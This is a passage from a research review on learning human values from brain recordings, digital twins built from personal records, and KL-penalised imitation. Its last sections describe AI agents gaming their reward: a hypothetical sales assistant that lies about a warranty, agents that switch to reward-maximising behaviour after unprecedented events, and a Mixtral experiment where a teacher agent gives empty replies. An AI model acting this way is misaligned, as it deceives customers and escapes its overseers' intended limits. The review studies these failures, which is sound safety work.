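Vision was one of the first areas researchers tried. In a 2018 study that Donoso cites, fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures made image classifiers better at recognising objects. The gains were larger for older classifiers with hand-designed features than for those using features from a modern network.

Donoso also cites a 2017 study that used EEG for the same purpose, but other researchers have disputed its results. Participants saw all the pictures of one category in a row. EEG signals drift slowly over a session, so a model could identify the category from the time of the recording, without learning anything about how the brain responds to each category.

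Training on behavioural data can also make networks more brain-like. Mineault and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people clicked on the parts of pictures that mattered for recognising an object. Networks trained to attend to those parts relied less on fine, fragile details and were harder to fool. Their activity also matched recordings of single neurons better, although the training used no neural data. Similarly, Centaur predicted fMRI signals better after training only on people's choices. A better match with the brain therefore doesn't require training on brain recordings, and a team that wants one should probably try click data first.

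### Brain signals as a verdict

Other researchers use people's brain signals to evaluate an agent's behaviour. When a person notices a mistake, EEG picks up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) reviews experiments that used this response to reward game-playing agents and simulated robots. Its own method uses fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light through the scalp to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface. The method uses this signal to adjust the robot's reward and its estimate of how good each action is, and to select which recorded examples the robot learns from most. An earlier paper, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), linked fNIRS signals to how well an agent was performing while somebody watched it.

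Donoso's strongest example of brain signals improving alignment is *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Ten people each judged 130 computer-generated images while wearing a cap with 64 electrodes. A classifier trained on the EEG predicted whether a person was satisfied, and was right 80.7% of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, another model rewrote the prompt and the image generator produced a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%.

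Much of that rise may come from retrying. If every attempt had a 65% chance of success and the system detected every failure, one retry would raise the success rate to 88% and two would raise it to 96%. The main comparison was with the first image rather than with the same number of retries without EEG. The signal also indicates only that the person is dissatisfied, so the rewriting model has to infer what was wrong.

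The EEG classifier also couldn't reveal anything missing from the participants' behaviour, because it learned from the buttons they pressed to say whether they were satisfied. At best, it could reproduce those answers. A button press that answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question gives one bit of information, while a classifier that is right 80.7% of the time gives about 0.3 bits. That is still valuable for people who can't press a button or speak, whom Zhang and colleagues want to help. But the image generators never changed during the experiment, so they can't have acquired anybody's preferences.

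### Moral judgement

The most direct attempt to transfer something like a value used fMRI data from people who read short stories about harmful, disgusting or neutral acts and rated how wrong each act was. Researchers trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of the stories. They also trained the models on a separate set of everyday moral questions and checked whether the brain data improved the models' answers.

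Training on brain recordings made no consistent difference. One model scored 1 percentage point higher on the hard questions and 2.5 points higher on the others, but both gains were within the margin of error. The study included 450 training runs.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because training on the fMRI data did not make the models any better at predicting brain activity for new stories. They had apparently learned little from the recordings, so there was little to transfer. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small.

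Even a success would not have shown that a goal had transferred, because the test was to judge whether an action was wrong, and someone can do that correctly without caring. Researchers would need to show that the recordings change how a model acts when nobody asks it for a moral opinion.

No study has shown that a model can acquire a person's goals from recordings of their brain. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen brain data improve a model in any way directly relevant to safety, and work since then has mostly concerned language, perception and feedback. Donoso mentions a 2025 study that used recordings from electrodes in the cingulate cortex to guide a model on a decision task, which is closer to reasoning but does not show the model acquiring a goal.

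Perhaps the closest result appears in Branwen's *‘brain imitation learning’ directory* of related research. In 2018 McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict drivers' bodily stress responses from what they saw on the road. They then used its predictions as part of the reward for a simulated driver, which had fewer collisions while it learned. This is a narrow form of human caution, and it changed the agent's behaviour. However, the stress signal came from the drivers' pulse, not their brains, and the researchers had chosen caution in advance as the trait they wanted.

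### When brain data are worth their cost

Mineault and colleagues think neural data would be worth collecting when behaviour can't provide the information at all, or when brain recordings provide more information for the same money.

The second standard is hard to meet because behaviour is cheap to record. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, and by one estimate, many other kinds of behaviour convey at most 10. Among the brain-reading systems that Mineault and colleagues survey, implanted electrodes have reached 13 bits per second when decoding speech. fMRI has reached about 7, but scanners are expensive to run. An EEG system for free spelling reached 1.3, and fNIRS less than 0.1. Some EEG systems are much faster, but they require people to look at flickering symbols, which reveals little about thought. Mineault and colleagues consider implanted electrodes and functional ultrasound, which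 images blood flow with sound waves, the best candidates for larger projects.

These rates mostly measure how fast a machine can recover something the experimenters already know, such as the sentence a person is trying to say, not how much a recording reveals about an unspoken motive. A slow method could still be worthwhile if it revealed something a person would never say, which is the first of the two situations. Mineault and colleagues list motivation, intent, malice and deceit as possible examples.

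Learning to read such states is difficult. To find out which pattern of brain activity goes with malice, researchers need cases where they know someone was malicious, and they usually know this from what the person said or did. They could ask volunteers to lie, but a volunteer who lies on request may have little in common with the cashier who is thinking about the camera.

Noise makes this harder. If the signal in one trial is a fifth as strong as the noise, it takes an average of 25 trials to make them equal and 100 to make the signal twice as strong. Researchers can show someone a flashing light 100 times, but a person can read a particular insult for the first time only once. They can instead average over a hundred people, and Donoso thinks training could make good use of such group patterns. Averaging across people suits Branwen's plan to learn what brains have in common, but it is a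 poor fit for the plan to copy unusually kind donors, because it removes whatever makes them unusual.

fMRI signals also peak five to eight seconds after the activity that causes them, and recording sessions are short compared with the time people spend pursuing their goals. Few people will lie in a scanner for more than an hour or two at a time, whereas a mathematician may work on a proof for weeks. Donoso suggests recording people on short problems and having the model break long ones into pieces of that size, but he admits that what the model learns from short problems may not carry over to long ones. Loyalty, ambition and the wish to finish a difficult project may leave even less trace in an hour of recordings.

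To deal with noise, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for a long time, at least ten hours each and ideally hundreds. One project has already scanned people watching about 50 hours of the sitcom *Friends*. They also want recordings of people playing complex games that involve cooperation and ethics, such as Minecraft or the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Diplomacy would be a particularly good game for studying hidden goals. A player may send an ally friendly messages for several turns while planning to betray them, and the eventual attack confirms the plan. Researchers could test whether a model given brain recordings predicts the betrayal earlier than one given only the moves and messages. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on brain recordings from any game.

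## Whether a person's records predict what that person will do

Few people will spend hundreds of hours in a scanner, but most leave years of posts, messages, clicks and survey answers. Developers can use these records to build a digital twin of a particular person. Wyeth hoped that a faithful model of a person would share their values, and others want to copy unusually kind donors. Both ideas work only if a person's records contain enough information to make the model faithful.

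Predicting a person can mean several things, and a model can be good at one of them and bad at the rest. It might estimate personality traits, such as how outgoing or anxious the person is. It might predict their answers to a survey, or their next action, such as which app they open or how they reply to a post. It might also predict how their life turns out, for example whether they lose their job.

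The source of the records matters too. Online activity is plentiful and shows what people do in everyday life, but it leaves out most of their reasons. Interviews let people explain themselves. In a questionnaire, everyone answers the same questions, so people are easy to compare, but it covers only what its designers thought to ask.

### Facebook likes and family histories

In 2013 Kosinski and colleagues analysed the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers who had also filled in questionnaires. Given a Democrat and a Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Personality was harder to predict: the correlations between predicted and actual scores on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) ranged from about 0.3 to 0.43. A correlation of 1 means that predictions rise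 and fall exactly with the real scores, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

Two years later Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a similar model's personality judgements with those of people's friends and relatives. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaires, against 0.49 for the human judges. It was more accurate than a colleague with about 10 likes and more accurate than a spouse with 300. The comparison somewhat favoured the model, because it had been trained on thousands of other people's likes and questionnaires and the friends had not. The personality scores also came from what people said about themselves, which may not predict what they do on a given occasion. For example, someone who scores high on conscientiousness may still hand in a report late.

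The Fragile Families Challenge tried to predict what happens to people. Its organisers had data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine, mostly from interviews and questionnaires. In all, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The results, published in 2020, were poor. The organisers scored each model by

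R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only 11% smaller than if the model had guessed the average every time. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

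More data might have helped, because a few thousand families is a small sample for so many variables. But some causes of eviction, such as an illness or a landlord's decision to sell, happen after the records end.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from interviews. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script sociologists had written about people's life stories and views on social issues, and adding its own follow-up questions. The researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They compared the twin's answers with the person's on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The participants answered the same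 questions again two weeks later.

The best-known result is that the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. This is a relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves on the retest = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 85%

A twin gave the person's actual answer to about 69 questions in 100, compared with 27 for random guessing. Twins given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a relative accuracy of 71%.

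Relative accuracy reasonably allows for people's inconsistency, since no twin could be expected to match an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But it isn't the share of a person that the twin has captured, and it can even exceed 100%. The person from the first section who picks A seven times in ten gives the same answer on only 58% of retests, while a model that always picks A matches them 70% of the time. The model's relative accuracy is therefore 121% (70/58).

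*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this study the strongest evidence so far on how closely a twin can match its target, but points out that it covers only recorded answers. The study didn't test whether a twin could convince the target's friends in conversation, or whether it would stay accurate over the years.

### Why high accuracy can mean very little

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, and 900 say "yes". A model with no information about any of them can predict "yes" every time and be right for 90%. If people repeat their own answer 92% of the time, the model's relative accuracy is 98% (90/92), even though it is wrong about all 100 people who said "no".

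Suppose instead that a twin correctly identifies 50 of those 100 people but wrongly predicts a "no" from 60 of the others. It is right for only 890 people, so its accuracy is lower, at 89%. But its predictions have a correlation of 0.42 with the real answers, while the model that always predicts "yes" gets no credit for correlation. Only the twin has learned anything about individuals. This base-rate problem affects any test in which most people give similar answers.

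A later revision of the study by Park and colleagues, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, shows how large the problem is. The last column below rescales the results so that 0% is the score for always giving the sample's most common answer and 100% is the score for the person's own retest.

| What the prediction uses | Agreement with the person | Relative accuracy | Progress from commonest answer to retest |
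|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic twins had a relative accuracy of 76% but were hardly better than a model that gave everyone the same answers. Adding the interview closed half of the gap in accuracy between the twins and the retest, a substantial gain from two hours of conversation.

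Much of that gain came from ordinary inference. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone says they are a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered agreement by only 0.7 points, so people's way of talking mattered little. Randomly removing 80% of the transcript lowered agreement by 2.3 points.

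Richer records also improved personality estimates. On a five-point scale, always guessing the sample's average gave a typical error of 0.65 points, and demographic twins did no better. Twins with both the interview and the survey answers had an error of 0.47, compared with 0.30 for people's own retests.

### New questions for the same people

General Social Survey questions are mostly about settled opinions and circumstances. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked less familiar questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used digital twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and other subjects, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These studies had 164 outcomes in total, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered the studies and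 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick the favourable ones afterwards.

The researchers divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, and subtracted the result from one to get the accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who scored higher had twins that scored higher too.

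| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, but no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers barely improved accuracy over demographics alone. They did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

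Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4. Twins built only from demographics answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins built from the full records answer 3 and 5, which is still off by one point each but correctly shows which person feels less in control. This would help someone who only wanted to rank people, but not someone who wanted a copy of either person.

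The researchers describe five distortions. One is that the twins varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also stereotyped, closer to those of the demographic twins than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers were slanted, expressing more trust in other people and less objection to algorithms in hiring than the real people's answers did.

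Lastly, the twins were too rational. They drew on facts that their originals didn't know and chose the sensible answer too often. For example, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in one scenario. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on which of five language models produced the answers.

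Zhang and Ma also show why published correlations can differ so much. Across 17 tasks, their twins' accuracy was between 68% and 72%. When they compared people on one question at a time, most correlations were below 0.30. When they compared each person's answers to different questions, the correlations were much higher. But the second method also has the base-rate problem, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and disagrees with others, and a twin can score well just by giving the common answers. According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues used the second method to calculate the much higher correlations in their original study.

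Better models and richer records can reduce some of the distortions. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of questions and with the real person on 61%. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. Excessive rationality was the only distortion Park and colleagues measured that didn't shrink.

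### Old surveys and old posts

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from a German household survey not designed for the purpose. They gave language models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and tested the models on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found. In the same set-up, one model reached an accuracy of about 65% with no personal information and 76% with all of a person's answers.

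The better correlation is likely due to the test questions. It can't be due to stronger models, because these were fairly small ones that run on a single processor. Only about 4% of the questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while more than half were about migration, housing and work. A person's job, income and country of birth are good clues to their other circumstances. The answers also came from the same year of the same survey as the details the model was given, so the model was filling gaps in a description of the person, not forecasting what they would do later.

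Kinzinger and Hartmann also considered which answers would be most useful for building a twin. If 99% of people say "yes" to a question, an answer to it does little to distinguish one person from another. They measured this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of people who say "yes". An evenly split question scores 1 bit and one with 99% agreement scores 0.08. But when they gave the models the highest-scoring questions first, the twins did no better than with the same number of questions picked at random. The amount of information mattered more than this way of choosing it.

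Online writing has been less useful than survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The data came from the same Facebook app as the studies of likes. The models often had a low average error, but sometimes they did just as well without the posts. For openness, one model, Gemma, had an error of 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them.

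The errors were largest for unusual people. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The model tended to describe everyone as fairly open, which was true of most of these users.

These were older models, and the posts averaged fewer than 900 words per person, so newer models with more text might do better. The models also hadn't been trained on other users' posts and questionnaires, as the models of likes had been on other users' likes. Still, the result is discouraging for copying unusually kind people from their writing, because a twin that drifts towards the average loses the kindness that made the person worth copying.

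### The next reply and the next tap

A survey answer is at best an indirect sign of what somebody does online. *TwinVoice*, by Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), includes a test on real social media posts. A model reads about 15 of a user's earlier posts on a Chinese microblog, then a new post that the user replied to, and has to pick the user's real reply from four options. The other three are replies that other people wrote to similar posts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right 53.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

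Ordinary posts would probably be harder, because Du and colleagues kept the 2,000 cases in which the real reply most clearly resembled the user's earlier posts compared with the other options. When the models wrote their own replies, and a judge model picked which of the four options best fitted the user, the best score fell to 38.7%. On a sample of 50 multiple-choice items, three human experts averaged 64% and GPT-5 got 60%. With so few items, that difference could easily be chance, so 15 posts may not be enough for anybody to do much better.

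Scores were higher on messages from the chat app Telegram, where Claude Sonnet 4 reached 84.4%. But Du and colleagues used GPT-5 to write wrong options for that test, so a model could partly succeed by recognising which message was written by a human rather than by GPT-5.

Phones provide a fuller record. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, collected a month of screenshots from 20 people's phones, covering about three hours a day for each person. A vision model turned the screenshots into descriptions of more than 360,000 actions. The researchers then trained a model, LongNAP, to predict what each person would do next. It writes out what the person seems to be doing, uses this to search its earlier notes, and makes a prediction. Training needs no extra labels, because the researchers can check each prediction against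 what the person does next.

Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what happened. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored 0.5 or more, and among its highest-confidence predictions the figure was 26%. A threshold of 0.5 is also fairly lenient. In one example that scored 0.52, the user was switching between a cricket match and charts of an experiment. The prediction included both activities, but many of the clicks were wrong and it had the user return to the match at the wrong moment.

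This result is still useful because a phone offers thousands of possible next actions. LongNAP's average score was 39% higher than the best prompting-only model's. A version trained on several people also beat prompted models on people outside its training data, though by a smaller margin, so part of what it learns is how people in general use their phones.

Acting as someone for a whole day requires many correct predictions in a row. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?*, tested language models on 1,001 characters from novels and biographies. At each of 10 to 20 steps, a model had to choose what the character did next from four options. The best model averaged 57% accuracy. If each step were independent, it would have a 0.4% chance of getting ten in a row right.

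Li and colleagues also found that early errors made later ones more likely. Their multiple-choice test gave the model the character's real choices at every earlier step. A twin acting on its own would have only its own earlier choices to go on, so it could drift further from the person, as driving systems trained to imitate people drift off the road. The study used older models. Characters in novels may also be less predictable than real people because authors like surprises, and every model did better on the multiple-choice questions about characters from non-fiction.

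### Training on many people's records

Developers can also train models on social media posts or survey responses from many people, hoping this makes it easier to imitate any one of them. HumanLLM does this with social media posts, and Socrates with 2.9 million responses to 210 social science experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that on entirely new studies, Socrates matched the spread of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o did. But this doesn't show that it can predict an individual's answers, since a model can correctly predict that 30% of people will refuse an offer without predicting which people will refuse.

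Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) aim more directly at individuals in *Socio-Foundation*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on tasks from 14 collections of human behaviour, including HumanLLM's data and the chains of actions from novels. Its average score across 29 measures was 11 points higher than that of the model they started from, and it also improved on three kinds of task that it hadn't trained on. Some of the measures assess whether a reply sounds natural or achieves a goal in conversation, so the average doesn't show how well the model tells people apart.

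Models trained on psychology experiments haven't yet made better twins. When Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1, they did worse.

### One player's games

Chess is unusually well suited to predicting individuals because online players leave thousands of recorded decisions of the same kind. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), researchers started with a Maia network that imitates players rated about 1900 and trained a separate copy for each of 400 players on 80% of that player's games. They tested each model on games it hadn't seen, including some played later. The personal models predicted their players' moves better than the general Maia networks did, and could identify a player from a set of moves.

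Identifying someone is much easier than predicting what they will do. Suppose a model of one player gives each of his moves a probability 5% higher than a model of his rival does. A move with a 50% chance under the rival's model would have a 52.5% chance under the player's own, so knowing who is playing barely helps to predict the next move. But over ten games of 40 moves each, the advantage multiplies to 1.05⁴⁰⁰, or about 300 million to one, which is enough to tell the two players apart almost with certainty.

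Newer methods need much less data from each player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from Maia-2, which represents players by skill level, and represents them as individuals instead. The method, Maia4All, first learns from a group of prototype players with about 2,500 games each. For a new player, it starts from the prototypes that the player resembles and adjusts the representation using as few as 20 of the player's games. So few games are enough only because the model has already learned a great deal about how chess players differ.

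*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the field's usual measure of success, which is how often the model's most likely move matches the player's. People vary their play, but a model that always picks their most common move can score well without reproducing that variety.

### Predicting conduct in new situations

Across these studies, prediction works best when the records resemble what they are used to predict. Thousands of a player's moves help to predict more moves, and facts about a household help to predict other facts about it. Interviews and long questionnaires predict a person's opinions and personality scores well. Likes predict traits moderately well once a model has learned from many other people, while a small sample of posts adds little. A month of phone use improves predictions of the next few actions, though most of those predictions are still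 wrong. Life outcomes years later are hard to predict from any of these records.

Behaviour with real consequences has been harder to predict than opinions. Park and colleagues' participants also played five games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, always guessing the sample's average gave a typical error of 0.28. Twins given the interview had the same error, and those given both the interview and survey answers had an error of 0.29. People's own retests had an error of 0.21, so better prediction was possible. Further training on people's records reduced the error to 0.24, but the resulting model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

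Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. If so, longer interviews might not improve predictions much, and records of past choices with real consequences would be more useful.

A proper test would use a situation that was new to the people in it. Suppose a company is about to stop asking for receipts for small expenses. Before the change, researchers build twins of 1,000 employees from a year of emails and computer use to predict who will start to overclaim. The company can later check the claims against card payments. If 100 people overclaim, a prediction that nobody will would be right for 90% of employees, so the researchers should count how many of the 100 the twins identify and how many honest people they wrongly flag. The twins' predictions would have to be better than those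 of a model given only ages and job titles, and preferably better than close colleagues' guesses too.

Relative accuracy would not help here, because nobody can meet a situation for the first time twice. If a prediction were wrong, it would be hard to tell whether the twin was inaccurate or the person could just as easily have acted differently. Researchers could partly get around this by testing the same twins on several unrelated changes, such as a promotion, a windfall and a threat of redundancy. If the twins keep identifying the people who depart from the majority, without records of anything similar, they have probably captured dispositions that carry over to new situations. Researchers should then run the twins for months on the twins' own earlier choices, since a twin that correctly predicts each expense claim from the person's real earlier claims might still behave quite differently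 when it files every claim itself.

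## Whether human-likeness survives further training

Few useful agents are trained only to imitate humans. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with its Minecraft imitator, and often combine the reward with a penalty for departing from human behaviour.

### The price of acting unlike a person

The usual cost is a KL penalty, the same device that Donoso uses in his formulas. Let τ(a) be the probability that an imitator gives to action a, π(a) the probability that the agent gives it, and r(a) its reward. The agent maximises

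Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best choice of π, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another can't raise the total. So the marginal value of probability must be the same for every action:

r(a) − λ ln(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ = constant

Solving this for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(r(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent takes the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

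Suppose an AI sales assistant can lie about a warranty to close a sale. People in its position lie 0.1% of the time, and lying earns the assistant one more unit of reward than honesty.

| λ | Factor by which the odds of lying rise | How often the agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving λ squares the factor, so an agent can go from mostly honest to almost always lying after a modest change in one setting.

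The rarity of a lie in the human records gives only limited protection against it. The agent lies about half the time when the extra reward for lying equals λ × ln(1/τ). This is 6.9λ for a lie people tell once in a thousand cases and 13.8λ for one they tell once in a million, so making the lie a thousand times rarer only doubles the reward needed. A large enough reward can make any action likely unless the imitator gives it a probability of exactly zero.

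### Strong play that still looks human

Researchers first showed how well the compromise can work in board games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to the Maia chess networks. Their program looks ahead from each position, and its choices approximately maximise the estimated value of a move minus a cost for departing from Maia's preferences. (This cost swaps the two distributions in the KL formula, which they found made little practical difference.)

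A moderate amount of search made the program both stronger and more human. The Maia network for players rated about 1900 picked the human's move 53.2% of the time without search and 54.3% with it. When the researchers let the search stray too far from Maia's predictions, the figure fell to 52.4%. In Go, search raised the match rate from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against those that only imitated. A little search probably improves prediction because good players also look ahead. The much smaller gain of 0.2 percentage points for players rated about 1100 fits this explanation.

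Diplomacy is a harder test because its seven players have to cooperate, so an agent with strange habits will struggle to find allies. The researchers used a version without messages, in which players signal their intentions only through their moves. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted orders more accurately than search without a penalty. DORA, an agent that had learned entirely by playing itself, predicted only 29.1% of the orders.

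In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also used the penalty during training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing itself while the penalty pulled it towards human play. It modelled other players with a range of λ values and used a low one itself, so it predicted that they would stick to human habits more closely than it did.

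Sixty-two people played in a tournament of 200 games, each with six humans and one agent, without knowing which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share is 14%, and ranked first and third. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans. But three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

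Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began as a human imitator and then played against itself with no penalty for departing from human play. It drifted away from human play as training went on, which suggests that, in this game at least, agents stay human-like only while the penalty is in place.

Later work has used better imitators and moved beyond games. *Matilda* (2026) describes a chess program, guided by Maia-3, that works above a rating of 2500, whereas earlier human-like programs mostly covered club players. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to driving. The agents had about 63 years of simulated practice, with a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Without human data, they drove aggressively and threaded through narrow gaps. The researchers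 then added a penalty for driving differently from a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving.

| Training | Collisions it caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Practice and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The agents learned to wait for other vehicles from half an hour of data, but they also left the road more often, so their overall success rate hardly changed. The other vehicles replayed recorded journeys and couldn't react to the agents, so this was an imperfect test of driving among people.

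The direction of the penalty matters more here than in chess. Cornelisse and colleagues' version mainly discourages an agent from dropping common human behaviour, and penalises it less for doing something people rarely do. With λ at 1, the sales assistant would lie 3.2% of the time under this version, compared with 0.27% if the penalty ran in the opposite direction. This version is good for teaching common courtesies but less effective at preventing rare harmful acts.

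### When the imitator can't rule something out

In games, developers want the agent to win, so rewarding wins matches their goal. Elsewhere the reward is often slightly wrong, and the penalty for departing from a learned imitator has to stop the agent from exploiting the error. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty can't do this reliably.

The difficulty arises because an imitator differs from the person it imitates. Suppose a nurse would never falsify a patient's chart. An imitator can't rule out falsification, so it gives it a probability of 0.1%, which adds only about 0.001 to its log loss each time she fills in a chart honestly. An agent penalised for diverging from the imitator could then falsify one chart in a thousand without any penalty, because it would match the imitator exactly, although the penalty would be infinite if it were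 measured against the nurse herself.

The gap is widest in situations that have never come up. Any rule that describes how the nurse behaves can be extended into a slightly longer one, such as "behave like her until the hospital first loses power for a week, then do whatever earns the most reward". If the power has never failed for that long, both rules fit her records perfectly. A careful predictor will give more weight to the shorter rule, but it has no grounds for dismissing the longer one. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to state, the longer rule keeps about a millionth of the shorter rule's weight.

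An agent can adopt that longer rule for a one-off penalty. Once it has followed the rule for a few steps, the imitator assigns a high probability to it continuing, so further steps add almost no penalty. KL penalties are measured in nats, and 20 bits is about 13.9 nats, so with λ at 0.1 the whole penalty is about 1.4 units of reward. If the rule earns an extra unit each day, the gain exceeds the penalty by the second day.

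Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. The penalty for switching to a nearly reward-maximising strategy after an unprecedented event is limited mainly by the length of the description needed to specify the reward and the event. The limit doesn't depend on how well the people in the records behaved or how long the agent goes on acting. Adding records helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows with the number of records more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In practice, developers of self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

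This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's reply that the records rule out a model that plans too well, because the nurse's longer rule fits every record. An imitator acting alone would follow that rule about one time in a million, whereas an agent trained on reward searches for it.

The proof concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible program, which no real network does. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a pretrained language model. An agent based on it played a teacher, the original Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Instead of a penalty for each nat, they gave the agent a fixed limit on the total number of nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

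With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few, after which Mixtral was itself likely to produce more. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

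A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to behave in a way that the imitator would about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. It is hard to be sure, because the web also contains dialogue worksheets with the replies left blank, and Mixtral may have learned from those. Either way, the penalty did not keep the agent acting like a teacher.

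The experiment supports the claim that agents can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't show that they will find strategies as elaborate as seizing control of their own reward. The results also suggest that measuring the penalty per token can mislead developers. A total of 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 per token, which sounds strict. But when the same total was spread over longer conversations, making the per-token figure even smaller, the 20-nat agent was silent even more of the time.

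### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every model of the person that remains reasonably plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it.

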